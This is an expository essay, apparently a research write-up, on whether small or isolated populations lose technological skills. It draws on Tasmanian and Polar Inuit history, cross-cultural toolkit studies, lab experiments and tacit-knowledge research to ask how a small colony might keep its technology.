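Claims about Tasmanian technology have always also involved judgments about the Tasmanians as a people. Europeans once regarded them, like the Fuegians, as primitive and degenerate humans. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, colonists killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal Tasmanians, and the authorities then moved survivors to Flinders Island. UniSC's *The archaeology of orality* describes what British officials did as genocide. The idea that the Tasmanians were already in decline was convenient for people who wished to excuse these actions, because it made the deaths look like the natural end of a failing race.

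The colonists also liked to believe, wrongly, that Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out. *Into the Heart of Tasmania* describes the notebooks of Ernest Westlake, who collected settlers' memories in 1908. The settlers' stories were full of shame and attempts to apportion blame, and they remembered Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last of her people. Cameron (2021), in *Tyereelore and Straitsmen*, tells how Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and remarks that others have theorized a great deal about them while few accounts of their lives come from the people themselves.

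Jones revived the older language in a 1977 paper, when he wondered whether isolation had doomed the islanders to "a slow strangulation of the mind". Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, attributes the phrase's fame partly to *The Last Tasmanian*, a successful film in which Jones appeared as narrator. Jones also asserted in the 1977 paper that the islanders had forgotten how to make fire. Taylor found that this claim, unlike his claim about fish, rested on a few ambiguous historical sources and no archaeological evidence. It was still widely accepted, which she attributes to how persuasive and popular his work was.

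Henrich rejects Jones's phrase. His model assumes all human groups have the same mental abilities, and it predicts losses in particular skills, not a general decay. He also thinks at least some Tasmanian groups could probably make fire. Still, he took much of his evidence from Jones, so it is worth checking which losses are supported by excavated objects and which by a story people were ready to believe.

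Scholars now put more weight on what the islanders knew. Researchers have shown how they used fire to turn unproductive forest into open woodland and grassland, a skill that does not appear in a count of tools. Some archaeologists argue that a simple-looking weapon can involve a good deal of know-how, and that ranking technologies from primitive to advanced comes from colonial thought. UniSC reports evidence that Tasmanian stories have lasted more than 12,000 years. This shows that a small population without writing can preserve some kinds of knowledge for thousands of years, although remembering a story is not the same as keeping a craft.

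The people who write this history have changed too. Cosgrove notes that the Tasmanian Aboriginal community supported his work on the Sisters Creek material. Shayne Breen's deep history of the island, reviewed in Inside Story, covers genocide alongside archaeology and has a foreword by the Indigenous scholar Greg Lehman. These changes don't alter the evidence that the islanders stopped making bone tools, but they mean researchers have to rule out the possibility that the islanders no longer needed the tools before writing of decline.

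### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are a much smaller population and give better evidence that people can lose skills they badly need. They live farther north than any other people. The usual account comes from Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which Seliger quotes at length in *Lost technologies, Seveneves, and The Secret of Our Success*. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the oldest and most knowledgeable people. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows, leisters (fish spears), or the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in a snow house. Their numbers fell until 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada arrived and taught them the lost skills.

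An epidemic in the 1820s cannot have caused the Inughuit to lose bows, leisters and kayaks, because they already had none by 1817, according to *Introducing the North Water*, a history of the region. The earlier date also undermines the claim in Henrich's book that older people had seen the lost tools in use when they were children and still could not recreate them. If the tools had disappeared well before 1817, few or none of the people alive in the 1850s would have seen the Inughuit use them.

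*Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes a slower, more complicated history. Around 1250, people brought a full set of sea-hunting equipment to the area. When the climate cooled at the start of the Little Ice Age, they stopped hunting bowhead whales and gave up their large harpoons and whaling boats. Later, after a period of isolation in which the population shrank, they also stopped building kayaks and other things that required wood. By the nineteenth century, they could hunt sea mammals only from the ice.

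Possible causes of the loss therefore include a changed climate, a lack of wood and a shortage of people. Nobody counted the population when the skills were disappearing. Visitors counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s, but the population may have been that small partly because skills had already been lost. *Introducing the North Water* suggests that epidemics brought by foreigners reduced the population and that poorer hunting equipment may have done so too.

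How the skills came back helps to separate these causes. About 16 migrants reached the Inughuit in the 1860s. According to *Living in an oasis*, their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after two killings on Baffin Island. In 1903, one of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon, build kayaks and hunt from them, and add long tunnels to their snow houses. He said reindeer and salmon had been plentiful there, but the Inughuit did not shoot the reindeer and had no implement for spearing the salmon.

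The kayaks do not prove much by themselves, because wood may have become easier to get. Europeans had been visiting since 1818, and the explorer John Ross thought at once of trading iron and wood for skins. Entrance tunnels are stronger evidence. People build them from snow, which the Inughuit had never been short of, so a lack of materials cannot explain why they did without them. Tunnels also make a house warmer, which is useful in any Arctic climate, so it is difficult to see why the Inughuit would have chosen not to build them. The obvious explanation is that nobody knew how. This account depends on one man's memory, some forty years later, of what his own group had contributed, and he had reason to be proud of it. Even so, the tunnels are a better example of a useful skill lost through ignorance than anything from Tasmania.

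It is unclear whether the knowledge faded gradually, as in Henrich's model, or disappeared suddenly when a few people died. Either could happen in a group of one or two hundred people. An earlier epidemic or a single bad winter might have killed everyone who knew a particular craft, but there is no record of such an event.

### Canoes in the Pacific

The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected other examples in *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912), which Henrich summarizes. In various parts of Oceania, people had stopped making canoes, pottery or bows and arrows. Rivers argued that neither a shortage of raw materials nor the arrival of better alternatives could consistently explain these losses.

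The loss of canoes is the most surprising. The people of the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy boats. When Rivers worked in the region in the early twentieth century, they had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had no canoes for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island there were building them again, but more crudely than before and not well enough for long voyages. On Mangareva, far to the east, rafts had also replaced sea-going canoes.

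Henrich says that all of these islands had the raw materials, and he finds it hard to believe that islanders had no need of a good canoe. The remaining explanations are small populations or sudden deaths, but he gives no population figures for the islands and no dates for when the canoes disappeared. Choice is also harder to rule out than he implies, because people who no longer had any reason to visit other islands might have let their big canoes rot and found a generation later that nobody could build one. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular model. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that only one or two places lost useful skills.

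### What a literate group can learn from these cases

None of these peoples had written instructions for the crafts they lost, so their history cannot show how well such instructions work. Seliger discusses *Seveneves*, a novel in which seven women in space become the ancestors of a new human race. He argues that such a group would fail even with all of humanity's recorded knowledge on disk, because too much skill is tacit. He may be right, but the Polar Inuit's experience does not prove it, because they recovered their skills from people who could demonstrate them and had no manual to try first. At the least, a literate group would know what it had lost and so have a reason to experiment. For example, people who had read about entrance tunnels could try building them from snow.

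The Inughuit are a more worrying precedent than the Tasmanians because they lost skills faster and their population was closer in size to the smallest proposed colonies. The Tasmanians' bone tools declined over about 4,500 years, or some 180 generations, and a colony that kept its skills for a tenth of that time would have done very well. The Inughuit lost skills in less than six centuries, and perhaps much faster once they had stopped building boats.

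It also suggests that a temporary shortage of material can cause a lasting loss of skill, a danger that Henrich's equation leaves out. If the Inughuit stopped building kayaks because they had no wood, the skill would have died with the last people who had practised it, and a later supply of wood would not have brought it back. A colony could lose a skill in the same way if it ran out of an imported catalyst and closed a chemical plant for forty years. When somebody found a local substitute, the colony would still have the manuals, but most of the plant's operators would be dead or long retired.

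Sixteen migrants were enough to restore the skills the Inughuit had lost, so even a little contact can reverse a large loss. A fully isolated colony could not rely on such visitors. It would have to keep some people practising skills it had no immediate use for, which would leave a small group with fewer people for other work.

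## Do smaller populations have simpler technology, in field data and in experiments?

Several researchers have compared many societies to see whether the smaller ones have fewer or simpler tools, after allowing for differences in climate and way of life. Most use Oswalt's method, which counts food-getting tools and their working parts but leaves out houses, clothing and medicine. They use the number of tools to measure how varied a toolkit is and the number of parts to measure how elaborate it is. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen.

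Tasmania looks less unusual when everyone's tools are counted the same way. Henrich had contrasted the Tasmanians' two dozen tools with hundreds more on the mainland, but Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced the mainland figure to a guess at the combined total for several peoples. By Oswalt's method, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi each had 11 food-getting tools, and three other Aboriginal peoples had 13, 15 and 16. But the numbers of parts differ more than Collard and colleagues acknowledge. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in all and the Tiwi's 14, while the other three toolkits had 32, 63 and 42.

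### Fishing tools in the Pacific

The best-known evidence that population size affects technology comes from Kline and Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which compared the marine foraging tools of ten island peoples around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this test because the sea makes the boundaries between populations clearer. Kline and Boyd also accounted for how much contact each people had with others, which earlier studies of continental peoples had not done.

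Larger populations had more tools, and their tools had more parts on average. According to Collard and colleagues, the result held when Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each group. Matt Ridley's newspaper column *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* gives some of the figures. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had more than five times as many fishing tools as Malekula, with 1,100, and its tools were about twice as complex. Contact with other groups seemed to help too. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 tools with an average of five parts. Remote Santa Cruz had almost as many people but only 24 tools, with an average of four parts.

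These differences are modest for such a wide range of population sizes. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula, so the gap between them is about a quarter more tools for each doubling of the population. At that rate, Yap's advantage over Santa Cruz equals the gain from between two and three doublings. Comparisons between pairs of islands are only a rough guide, but they suggest a settlement might gain as much from good contacts as from having several times as many residents.

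Ten societies is a small sample, and the causation could also run the other way. Better fishing gear feeds more people, so some islands may have had large populations because they had good tools. A colony's founders would choose its initial size, so the correlation is useful to them only to the extent that population size affects technology.

### Farmers and foragers

The main rival explanation is risk. The archaeologist Robin Torrence argued that people make more specialized tools when a failed hunt or harvest would be more dangerous, and that specialized tools tend to be more complex. An Arctic hunter who may get only one chance at a seal needs a better harpoon than someone with plenty of fruit nearby.

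Collard, Kemery and Banks (2005), in *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers*, tested this explanation against three others, based on population size, diet and how often people moved, using data from 20 hunter-gatherer peoples around the world. Population size did not predict the number of tools or their complexity. Only the measures of risk did, and these were based on temperature and plant growth.

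Studies of farmers and herders found the opposite. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 peoples on several continents and counted every tool each people used to grow, gather, process or store food. Population alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and temperature raised these figures only to about 30% and 41%. An earlier study of 45 farming and herding peoples, *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012), also found no effect of risk.

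By 2016, Collard and colleagues could find eight tests they considered adequate, meaning that each compared population size with at least one other explanation.

| Sample | Did population size matter? | What else mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 farming and fishing peoples in Oceania | Yes | Contact with other islands |
| 40 farming and herding peoples worldwide | Yes | Neither rainfall nor temperature |
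| 20 hunter-gatherer peoples worldwide | No | Risk |
| The same 20 peoples, with extra measures | No | Risk and mobility |
| 49 hunter-gatherer peoples worldwide | Not after allowing for risk and mobility | Risk |
| 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America | No | Risk |
| Types of stone point in Texas over more than 12,000 years | No | Global temperature |
| A change of fishing methods in California about 800 years ago | Probably not | The returns from fishing in a team |

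Two of the eight tests support an effect of population, and both concern people who produced their own food. All six tests on hunter-gatherers went against it. Later writers have relied on this count. For example, *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites it as growing support for a link between risk and complex culture.

The count makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six unfavourable studies use the same or very similar data, and that the Californian one does not test the theory. If they are right, only three separate tests went against an effect of population. The two favourable studies also overlap, since both samples include Malekula. A count of two studies to three is too close, and includes too few studies, to settle the question.

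The Californian case is still useful for thinking about a colony. As the population fell, people on the central coast gave up net fishing for hooks and lines, which brought in less food per hour of work. Brian Codding and Terry Jones reasoned that people losing a skill would return slowly to an older method. But the switch was fast and the hooks were of a new kind, so Codding and Jones concluded that net fishing, which takes a team, was no longer worth the effort. If so, the smaller population gave up a better technology because it had too few people to use it, even though they may still have known how.

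Collard and colleagues suggested three reasons why farmers and foragers might differ. Producing food might make toolkits more sensitive to population size. Hunter-gatherers might have stronger customs of sharing information, which would protect small groups from losing it. Or population size might matter only above some threshold, perhaps near 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in their earlier sample.

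With a threshold like that, a colony of 5,000 would be no better at keeping its skills than one of 500, but a colony of 500,000 would be. The Pacific data are some evidence against such a threshold, since Malekula's population was far below 12,000 and its toolkit was simple, as the theory predicts. If customs of sharing explain the difference, a colony could adopt them deliberately. In any case, the results for farmers are probably the better guide, because colonists would grow their food and depend on many more kinds of equipment than foragers do. But larger farming societies also tend to have more full-time specialists, which could produce the same correlation in a different way.

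### Whose knowledge does a census count?

Henrich's theory is about the effective cultural population, but most of these studies used a census or an ethnographer's estimate of a group's size. Henrich and colleagues consider this a fatal flaw in the results for hunter-gatherers, because foragers who live in a camp of a few dozen people may learn from hundreds of others over their lives. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) cites research on two hunter-gatherer populations in which people typically dealt with more than 300 adults of their own sex in a lifetime, or as many as 1,000 people counting everyone. An isolated colony of 500 would therefore give its members fewer people to learn from than a forager has.

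The 85-group study treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups in western North America as separate cases, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and held rituals together every year. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money, with shells from as far away as British Columbia. Henrich and colleagues compare treating such connected groups as separate cases to testing the theory by counting the tools used in different American cities.

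Henrich and colleagues also distrust the population figures. Nearly all of the unfavourable results were based on figures from a single book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared his numbers for 15 Californian groups with a separate review of the census evidence, and only one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, Binford gives 360 people and the review gives 3,900.

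Collard and colleagues reply that most of the population estimates for farmers came from the same kinds of sources, and that defenders of the theory accept the results for farmers. But random measurement errors usually hide a real relationship and seldom create a false one, so a positive result from poor population figures is better evidence than a negative result from equally poor figures. The positive result could still be wrong for other reasons, such as specialization or better tools allowing populations to grow.

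Their other answer is stronger. Among hunter-gatherers, toolkits are more complex where the land is less productive. Bad census figures could be hiding an effect of population only if the true populations were larger in those poorer places, but hunter-gatherers live more densely on richer land. A defender of the theory could reply that people on poorer land travel farther and depend on more distant neighbours, so they learn from more people even though fewer live nearby. Henrich and colleagues do say that risk and mobility could affect how many people share knowledge. That reply might be true, but it needs evidence of who was in contact with whom.

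Defenders of the theory can't explain every negative result by contacts that nobody counted, because researchers can measure contact or choose places where there was little of it. Kline and Boyd did this for islands, and finding no more tools on Yap than on Santa Cruz would have counted against the theory. For mainland groups, Henrich and colleagues recommend measuring what share of their tools neighbours have in common. The 85-group study checked only whether neighbours had similar numbers of tools, and two groups can each have ten tools without sharing any. A different study of many of the same peoples found that groups living closer together had more similar technology, even after controlling for ecology.

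Isolated groups with complex tools are the most direct challenge to the theory. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, cites the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik of east Greenland, who had complex implements even though each group could learn from only a few hundred people. The Polar Inuit are also the best example of a group that lost useful skills. A few hundred people might keep many difficult crafts and still lose some. But no one can use Henrich's equation to predict which crafts they will lose without measuring how hard each one is to learn, and without such a prediction almost any toolkit is consistent with the theory.

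A population's past also affects its toolkit. Derex and Mesoudi note that in some models a growing population can have fewer skills than a smaller one that is shrinking, because neither population's skills have had time to adjust to its size. A researcher who compared the two at one moment might conclude that population size had no effect, or that larger populations have fewer skills.

The sizes of ancient populations are even more uncertain. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate how densely populated Europe was when complex tools and art appeared there, and when other regions reached the same density. Those dates matched the appearance of complex tools and art in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Collard and colleagues note that later estimates from whole genomes suggest Europe's population was near a historic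 low when its complex tools and art appeared. Because the two methods give such different results, neither is strong evidence for or against the theory.

### Need as well as ability

Derex and Mesoudi suggest that risk affects how much technology people need and population limits how much they can keep, so the two are not the competing explanations that many arguments take them to be. People in a gentle climate might have far fewer tools than they could maintain, so adding or removing a few thousand people would make no difference. Population would have an effect only where people needed nearly as much technology as they could maintain.

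*Technological complexity and combinatorial invention in small-scale societies*, a September 2025 paper by the anthropologist Marcus Hamilton and his colleagues, models a society that wants to solve as many problems as it can without putting too much effort into developing tools. A sharp stick has many uses and takes little effort to develop, while a harpoon does a narrower job and requires people to invent more parts. As a toolkit grows, each new tool solves fewer additional problems, so at some point another one isn't worth the effort.

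Hamilton and his colleagues then analysed data on foraging and farming societies and found the same sublinear relationships all over the world, in which one quantity grew less than in proportion to another. This supports the idea that people everywhere face a similar trade-off. It also offers a reason why a people might have few kinds of tools without having lost any, though it doesn't test whether small populations lose skills. A colony in a hostile environment would have less freedom to choose to live with few tools, because no general-purpose tool can replace an oxygen plant, so it would be working close to whatever limit its population imposed.

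Counting a tool's parts can also miss how hard it is to make, as it does for the stone beads of Khambhat. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper from August 2026, separates how many tools a people has from how complex those tools are, and measures complexity partly by the number of steps needed to make each one. The number of steps seems closer than the number of parts to the difficulty of copying in Henrich's model.

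Henrich and colleagues object that the count of eight tests leaves out evidence from other subjects. In Polynesia, languages with more speakers gained new words faster, and those with fewer speakers lost words faster. This pattern resembles what the theory predicts for skills. Large cities also produce more patents than small ones. But Derex and Mesoudi report mixed results from research on languages generally, and they doubt that the theory applies to language, because a language can work just as well with fewer sounds or words. A study of folk tales did not find more complex tales in larger populations. Patents measure invention, and a colony could keep its technology with very little invention.

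### Small groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to groups of different sizes, so better tools can't be the reason a group is larger. Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments, from four research teams, in which larger groups did better.

Derex and colleagues (2013) put people in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen to play a computer game. Players watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, which was harder to make but brought in more food. They could see how well other group members had done and choose whom to copy. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep both kinds. Henrich and colleagues stress that small groups often fell back on the simpler tool and permanently lost the ability to make the better one. Henrich had proposed that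 this kind of switch to cruder technology happened in Tasmania.

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers in two experiments. In the first, beginners learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, only those with five teachers improved. The second started with trained experts in tying knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster among learners with a single teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

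This effect is large, but its mechanism differs from the one in Henrich's equation, where everyone copies one master and a larger population helps because more learners try. Muthukrishna's learners could learn different steps from different teachers and so correct each teacher's mistakes. Derex and Mesoudi point out that most of the successful experiments allowed this. That would be good news for a colony, because letting every apprentice study several people's work is easier than finding thousands more apprentices.

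A case from Tonga suggests that similar losses happen outside the laboratory. Bell studied weavers there who were learning a technique that was new to them, and their skill levels followed the lopsided Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed. Bell's estimates suggested that skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. According to Henrich and colleagues, Tongans had lost this technique after European contact. An old, tattered specimen in a museum collection provided a starting point for reconstructing it. An object can preserve part of a skill after the last practitioner has died, at least for people who already know how to weave.

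### When more people do not help

Some experiments found no benefit from larger groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after watching one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew farther over the generations only when each person watched one participant. Even then, the improvement was about the same as when people practised alone. People who watched four participants had access to better planes but did not make better ones, perhaps because they could not remember so many designs.

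Derex and Mesoudi object that the participants could not choose whom to watch and had to spend a minute and a half on each model, in random order, whereas in Henrich's theory, learners seek out the best. The objection is fair if the experiment is meant to refute Henrich, but trainees in real workshops can't always choose their instructors either, and they lose the time they spend watching a poor one. The result suggests that extra teachers help only if learners have enough time and some way to tell who is good. An earlier study also found no effect of group size, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task.

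Connecting everyone to everyone else can also slow progress. In an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), people could improve an existing design step by step or combine designs that had developed separately. In fully connected groups, people saw the same early successes and converged on similar solutions, so they had little to combine. Partly connected groups were slower at first, but they explored different possibilities and eventually reached more complex designs.

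Real societies may work in a similar way. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) argues that hunter-gatherers' networks, in which families belong to camps and camps belong to larger groups, help people combine separate traditions. The Hadza of Tanzania have only 39 tools, the simplest set of any living hunter-gatherers, but some of their arrows use up to nine materials. Derex and Mesoudi are more cautious, because a simulation that showed this benefit assumed that nobody ever lost a skill. In models that allow for loss, an intermediate amount of contact works best, and groups with too little contact can't keep the skills they have.

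They also suggest that the best amount of contact between groups depends on the skill. People can adopt an easy improvement after seeing it once, so rare visits are enough to spread it. A hard skill takes repeated demonstrations and many attempts, which require close contact. Dividing a colony into separate communities would therefore help less with preserving difficult skills than with producing new inventions. Dividing a colony of 1,000 people would also leave fewer learners of each skill in each half.

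### From an hour to a lifetime

Laboratory experiments show that the processes the theory describes can occur. People tend to copy those who succeed, and small groups lose useful techniques more often than large ones, even when everyone is trying to keep them. Differences in climate or wealth can't explain these results because the researchers set the group sizes.

These results are much harder to extend to a colony. In Henrich's equation, going from two people to sixteen has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 8,000, because both are eightfold increases. If the equation is right, small experiments are informative about large populations. But in Andersson and Törnberg's model, population size makes little difference above about 15 people. Both models predict that the groups in these experiments will benefit from more members, so we can't tell from the experiments which model describes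 a colony of thousands.

The learning is different too. A "generation" in a laboratory is someone who has spent a few minutes watching a stranger's work. An engineer trains for years, works beside older colleagues for decades, and can ask the same question again a month later, which should reduce the loss at each handover. But laboratory participants don't have to learn anything as difficult as making semiconductors, or maintain an unused skill for forty years. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how fast engineers would lose their skills, or whether good training would prevent the loss altogether.

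An online survival game offers a larger and longer test. In One Hour One Life, each player is born into a community as a helpless infant, ages a year every minute, and dies within an hour. Players build up technology from stones and plants to cars and radio transmitters. The most advanced items take 353 to 502 ingredients and appeared, on average, 6 to 17 hours after a community began, so later generations had to build on what earlier ones left. In *The rise and fall of technological development in virtual communities*, Vélez, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,700 communities and 428,255 lives played by 22,011 people. Half of the communities died out within about four hours, though the longest-lived lasted 15 days.

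Communities with more living members used more kinds of objects in each 20-minute period. So did communities whose members interacted more, though the effect was about half as large (0.31, against 0.62 for population). Interaction and population had similar effects (0.23 and 0.21) on how well communities kept the same objects in use from one period to the next. Keeping objects in use is closer to what a colony needs, and this result again suggests that a small group can partly make up for its size by working closely together.

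However, part of the effect of population is simply that twenty people will handle more kinds of objects in 20 minutes than five people, even if they all know the same things. The game also assigns players to communities at random but does not fix how large a community becomes, so good farms and tools may cause a community to grow. Vélez and colleagues call their data a quasi-experiment, and on population size it is closer to the field studies than to laboratory experiments.

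They also looked for early signs of collapse, which they defined as the death of the last member. The number of objects in use began to predict collapse three hours beforehand, or 180 years in the game. From about two hours and 40 minutes beforehand, communities that later collapsed also had more of their members in the same few jobs. In general, these communities used fewer kinds of objects but kept them in use more reliably, so greater stability was not always a good sign.

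Forgetting is unlikely to explain most of these failures. Players remember their previous lives, the most experienced have played for thousands of hours, and every birth brings in someone who may have learned to smelt iron in another community. Unlike a fully isolated colony, these communities in effect receive a constant supply of trained migrants. They still starved and lost the use of their technology, which suggests that a community can fail because it has too few people to do the work, even when its members know how.

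## Do specialists, books and schools protect an industrial society's skills?

An industrial colony would have manuals and schools, which the peoples who lost tools in Tasmania and Greenland did not have. Division of labour is a less certain advantage. Foragers share most of their skills widely. A colony that divided its work could have far more skills than any one member could learn, but each skill would depend on a few people.

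### Dividing knowledge among specialists

Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modelled this trade-off. As in the model of rare contact between populations, people invent tools at a fixed rate and larger groups are less likely to lose them. Here, though, people can learn and pass on only so much, so each tool becomes less safe as the total grows. If N people share t tools, the chance of losing any one of them in a single time step is:

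(0.002 / N) × 1.001^t

In the model, a specialized population consists of equal groups of specialists, or guilds, that have no tools in common. Each guild gains and loses tools as a separate small society would.

Specialization helps a large population because nobody has to learn everything. A thousand people who all learn the same things level off at about 2,850 tools. By then, they have so much to remember that each tool is about 17 times as likely to be lost as it would be if they had hardly any others. If the same thousand people split into ten specialist groups of 100, each group keeps about 350 tools, for a total of roughly 3,540. But a population of 100 does much worse when it splits, going from about 350 tools to about five in each of ten groups.

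A population divided into ten specialist groups does better than an undivided one only if it has more than about 813 people. Fewer groups lower this threshold, and four groups work best for 1,000 people.

The number of tools also fluctuates proportionally more in small groups. Over 300,000 time steps at constant population, a group of ten had between 0 and 12 tools, a group of 100 had between 306 and 395, and a group of 1,000 had between 2,766 and 2,964. In this model, a colony with ten chemists could lose all its chemistry at some point even if nothing else had gone wrong.

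Specialized populations suffered more from every kind of disturbance that Ben-Oren and colleagues tried:

| Situation | Tools in an undivided population | Tools in ten specialist groups |
|---|---|---|
| Steady population of 1,000 | about 2,850 | about 3,540 |
| Population varies between 600 and 1,000 | 2,140 to 2,850 | 1,520 to 3,580 |
| Population falls from 1,000 to 200 | about 850 (30% kept) | about 170 (5% kept) |
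| Population of 1,000, conditions keep changing | about 2,150 on average | about 1,700 on average |

A fall to 200 people is so destructive because it leaves each specialist group with only 20 members. Founding a colony can have the same effect, since a few hundred settlers from a highly specialized society will include few people from each specialty. Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the end of the Norse settlement in Greenland, which lasted from 986 until near the end of the fifteenth century. At its height it had several thousand people, perhaps too few to remain specialized once they lost touch with other Norse populations. Historians have proposed many other explanations, and the model cannot show which is right.

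The model may also help explain why population size seems to matter for farmers' toolkits but not for foragers'. Farming societies tend to be more specialized, and comparing societies with different degrees of specialization could hide the effect of population. Ben-Oren and colleagues found in records of 900 societies that larger populations had more specialized crafts, such as metalworking and boat building, even after accounting for shared ancestry and ecology. This fits the model, although large populations might specialize for other reasons.

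The figure of 813 is not a minimum for a colony, because it depends on rates of invention and loss that nobody has measured in a real craft. The model understates the risk of specialization in one respect, because all its groups shrink in proportion when the population falls. A real disaster could kill both of a colony's pharmacists and spare most of its farmers. In other respects the model overstates the risk. Its groups can't write anything down, and the main simulations have no way to move apprentices from a large group to one that is short of people, which any sensible colony would do.

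### How many people should know each skill?

A colony can also protect a skill by teaching it to more people. Suppose a colony has 1,000 essential skills with three holders each, and each holder has a 10% chance per decade of dying or retiring without a trained successor. If these losses are independent, the chance of losing all three holders of a skill in the same decade is 0.001, so the colony would lose an average of one skill per decade. With two holders per skill it would lose ten per decade, and with five it would lose about one every thousand years. These figures assume that the remaining holders train enough replacements by the start of the next decade to restore the full number.

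An epidemic breaks the assumption of independence, because it puts everyone at risk at once. Suppose one kills 30% of skill holders at random before they can train anybody:

| Holders per skill | Places to fill | Skills lost in an ordinary decade | Skills lost in the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 2.4 |

With five holders per skill, the epidemic does as much damage as about 2,400 years of ordinary turnover. If the holders of each skill worked together and either all died or all survived, the colony would lose about 300 skills no matter how many people held each one. Some holders of each skill should therefore live and work apart from the others.

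One person can fill several of these places, so 5,000 places do not require 5,000 specialists. But someone with ten skills has less time to practise each, and their death weakens the group's ability in all ten.

### Working from written instructions

In these calculations, a skill is lost when nobody alive has it. A literate colony would still have the manuals, but they would help less when more of the skill is tacit knowledge.

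The sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new machine spread from one laboratory to others. A Canadian defence laboratory had built a powerful gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1968 and announced it in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to in the summer of 1971, and interviewed their members. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

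Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Many failed after their first visit and had to go back or phone with more questions. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

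Physicists learned from the articles that the laser was possible and roughly how it was arranged. The writers left out details whose importance they had not recognized. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

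Instructions can also be more exact than the job requires. One laboratory received a set of equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes, got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that talking to these laboratories could have saved the first one perhaps six months and £2,000.

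A colony's manuals could be much better than these articles. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of the scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first. A later one included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. The laser was also so new that one of its developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. People who have built a machine for decades can write better instructions, but even generous and experienced writers can include only the details they know to be important.

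Skilled physicists can take years to reproduce a result. In 1999, researchers in the West first repeated Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how little energy a vibrating crystal loses, about 20 years after the originals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

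### Learning a trade again

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that a society could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if it stopped training designers. Anyone who wanted the weapons later would almost have to invent them again. In MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which describes the same research, American designers said in interviews that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working much like an apprentice beside senior designers. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to put everything a designer knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not.

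Schooling gave these people a start, but they still needed the years of practice that followed. Those years would be a burden on a small colony. If a specialist trains for ten years and then works for thirty, keeping three fully trained people in the job requires one trainee at all times, so a quarter of the people in that trade would always be learning it.

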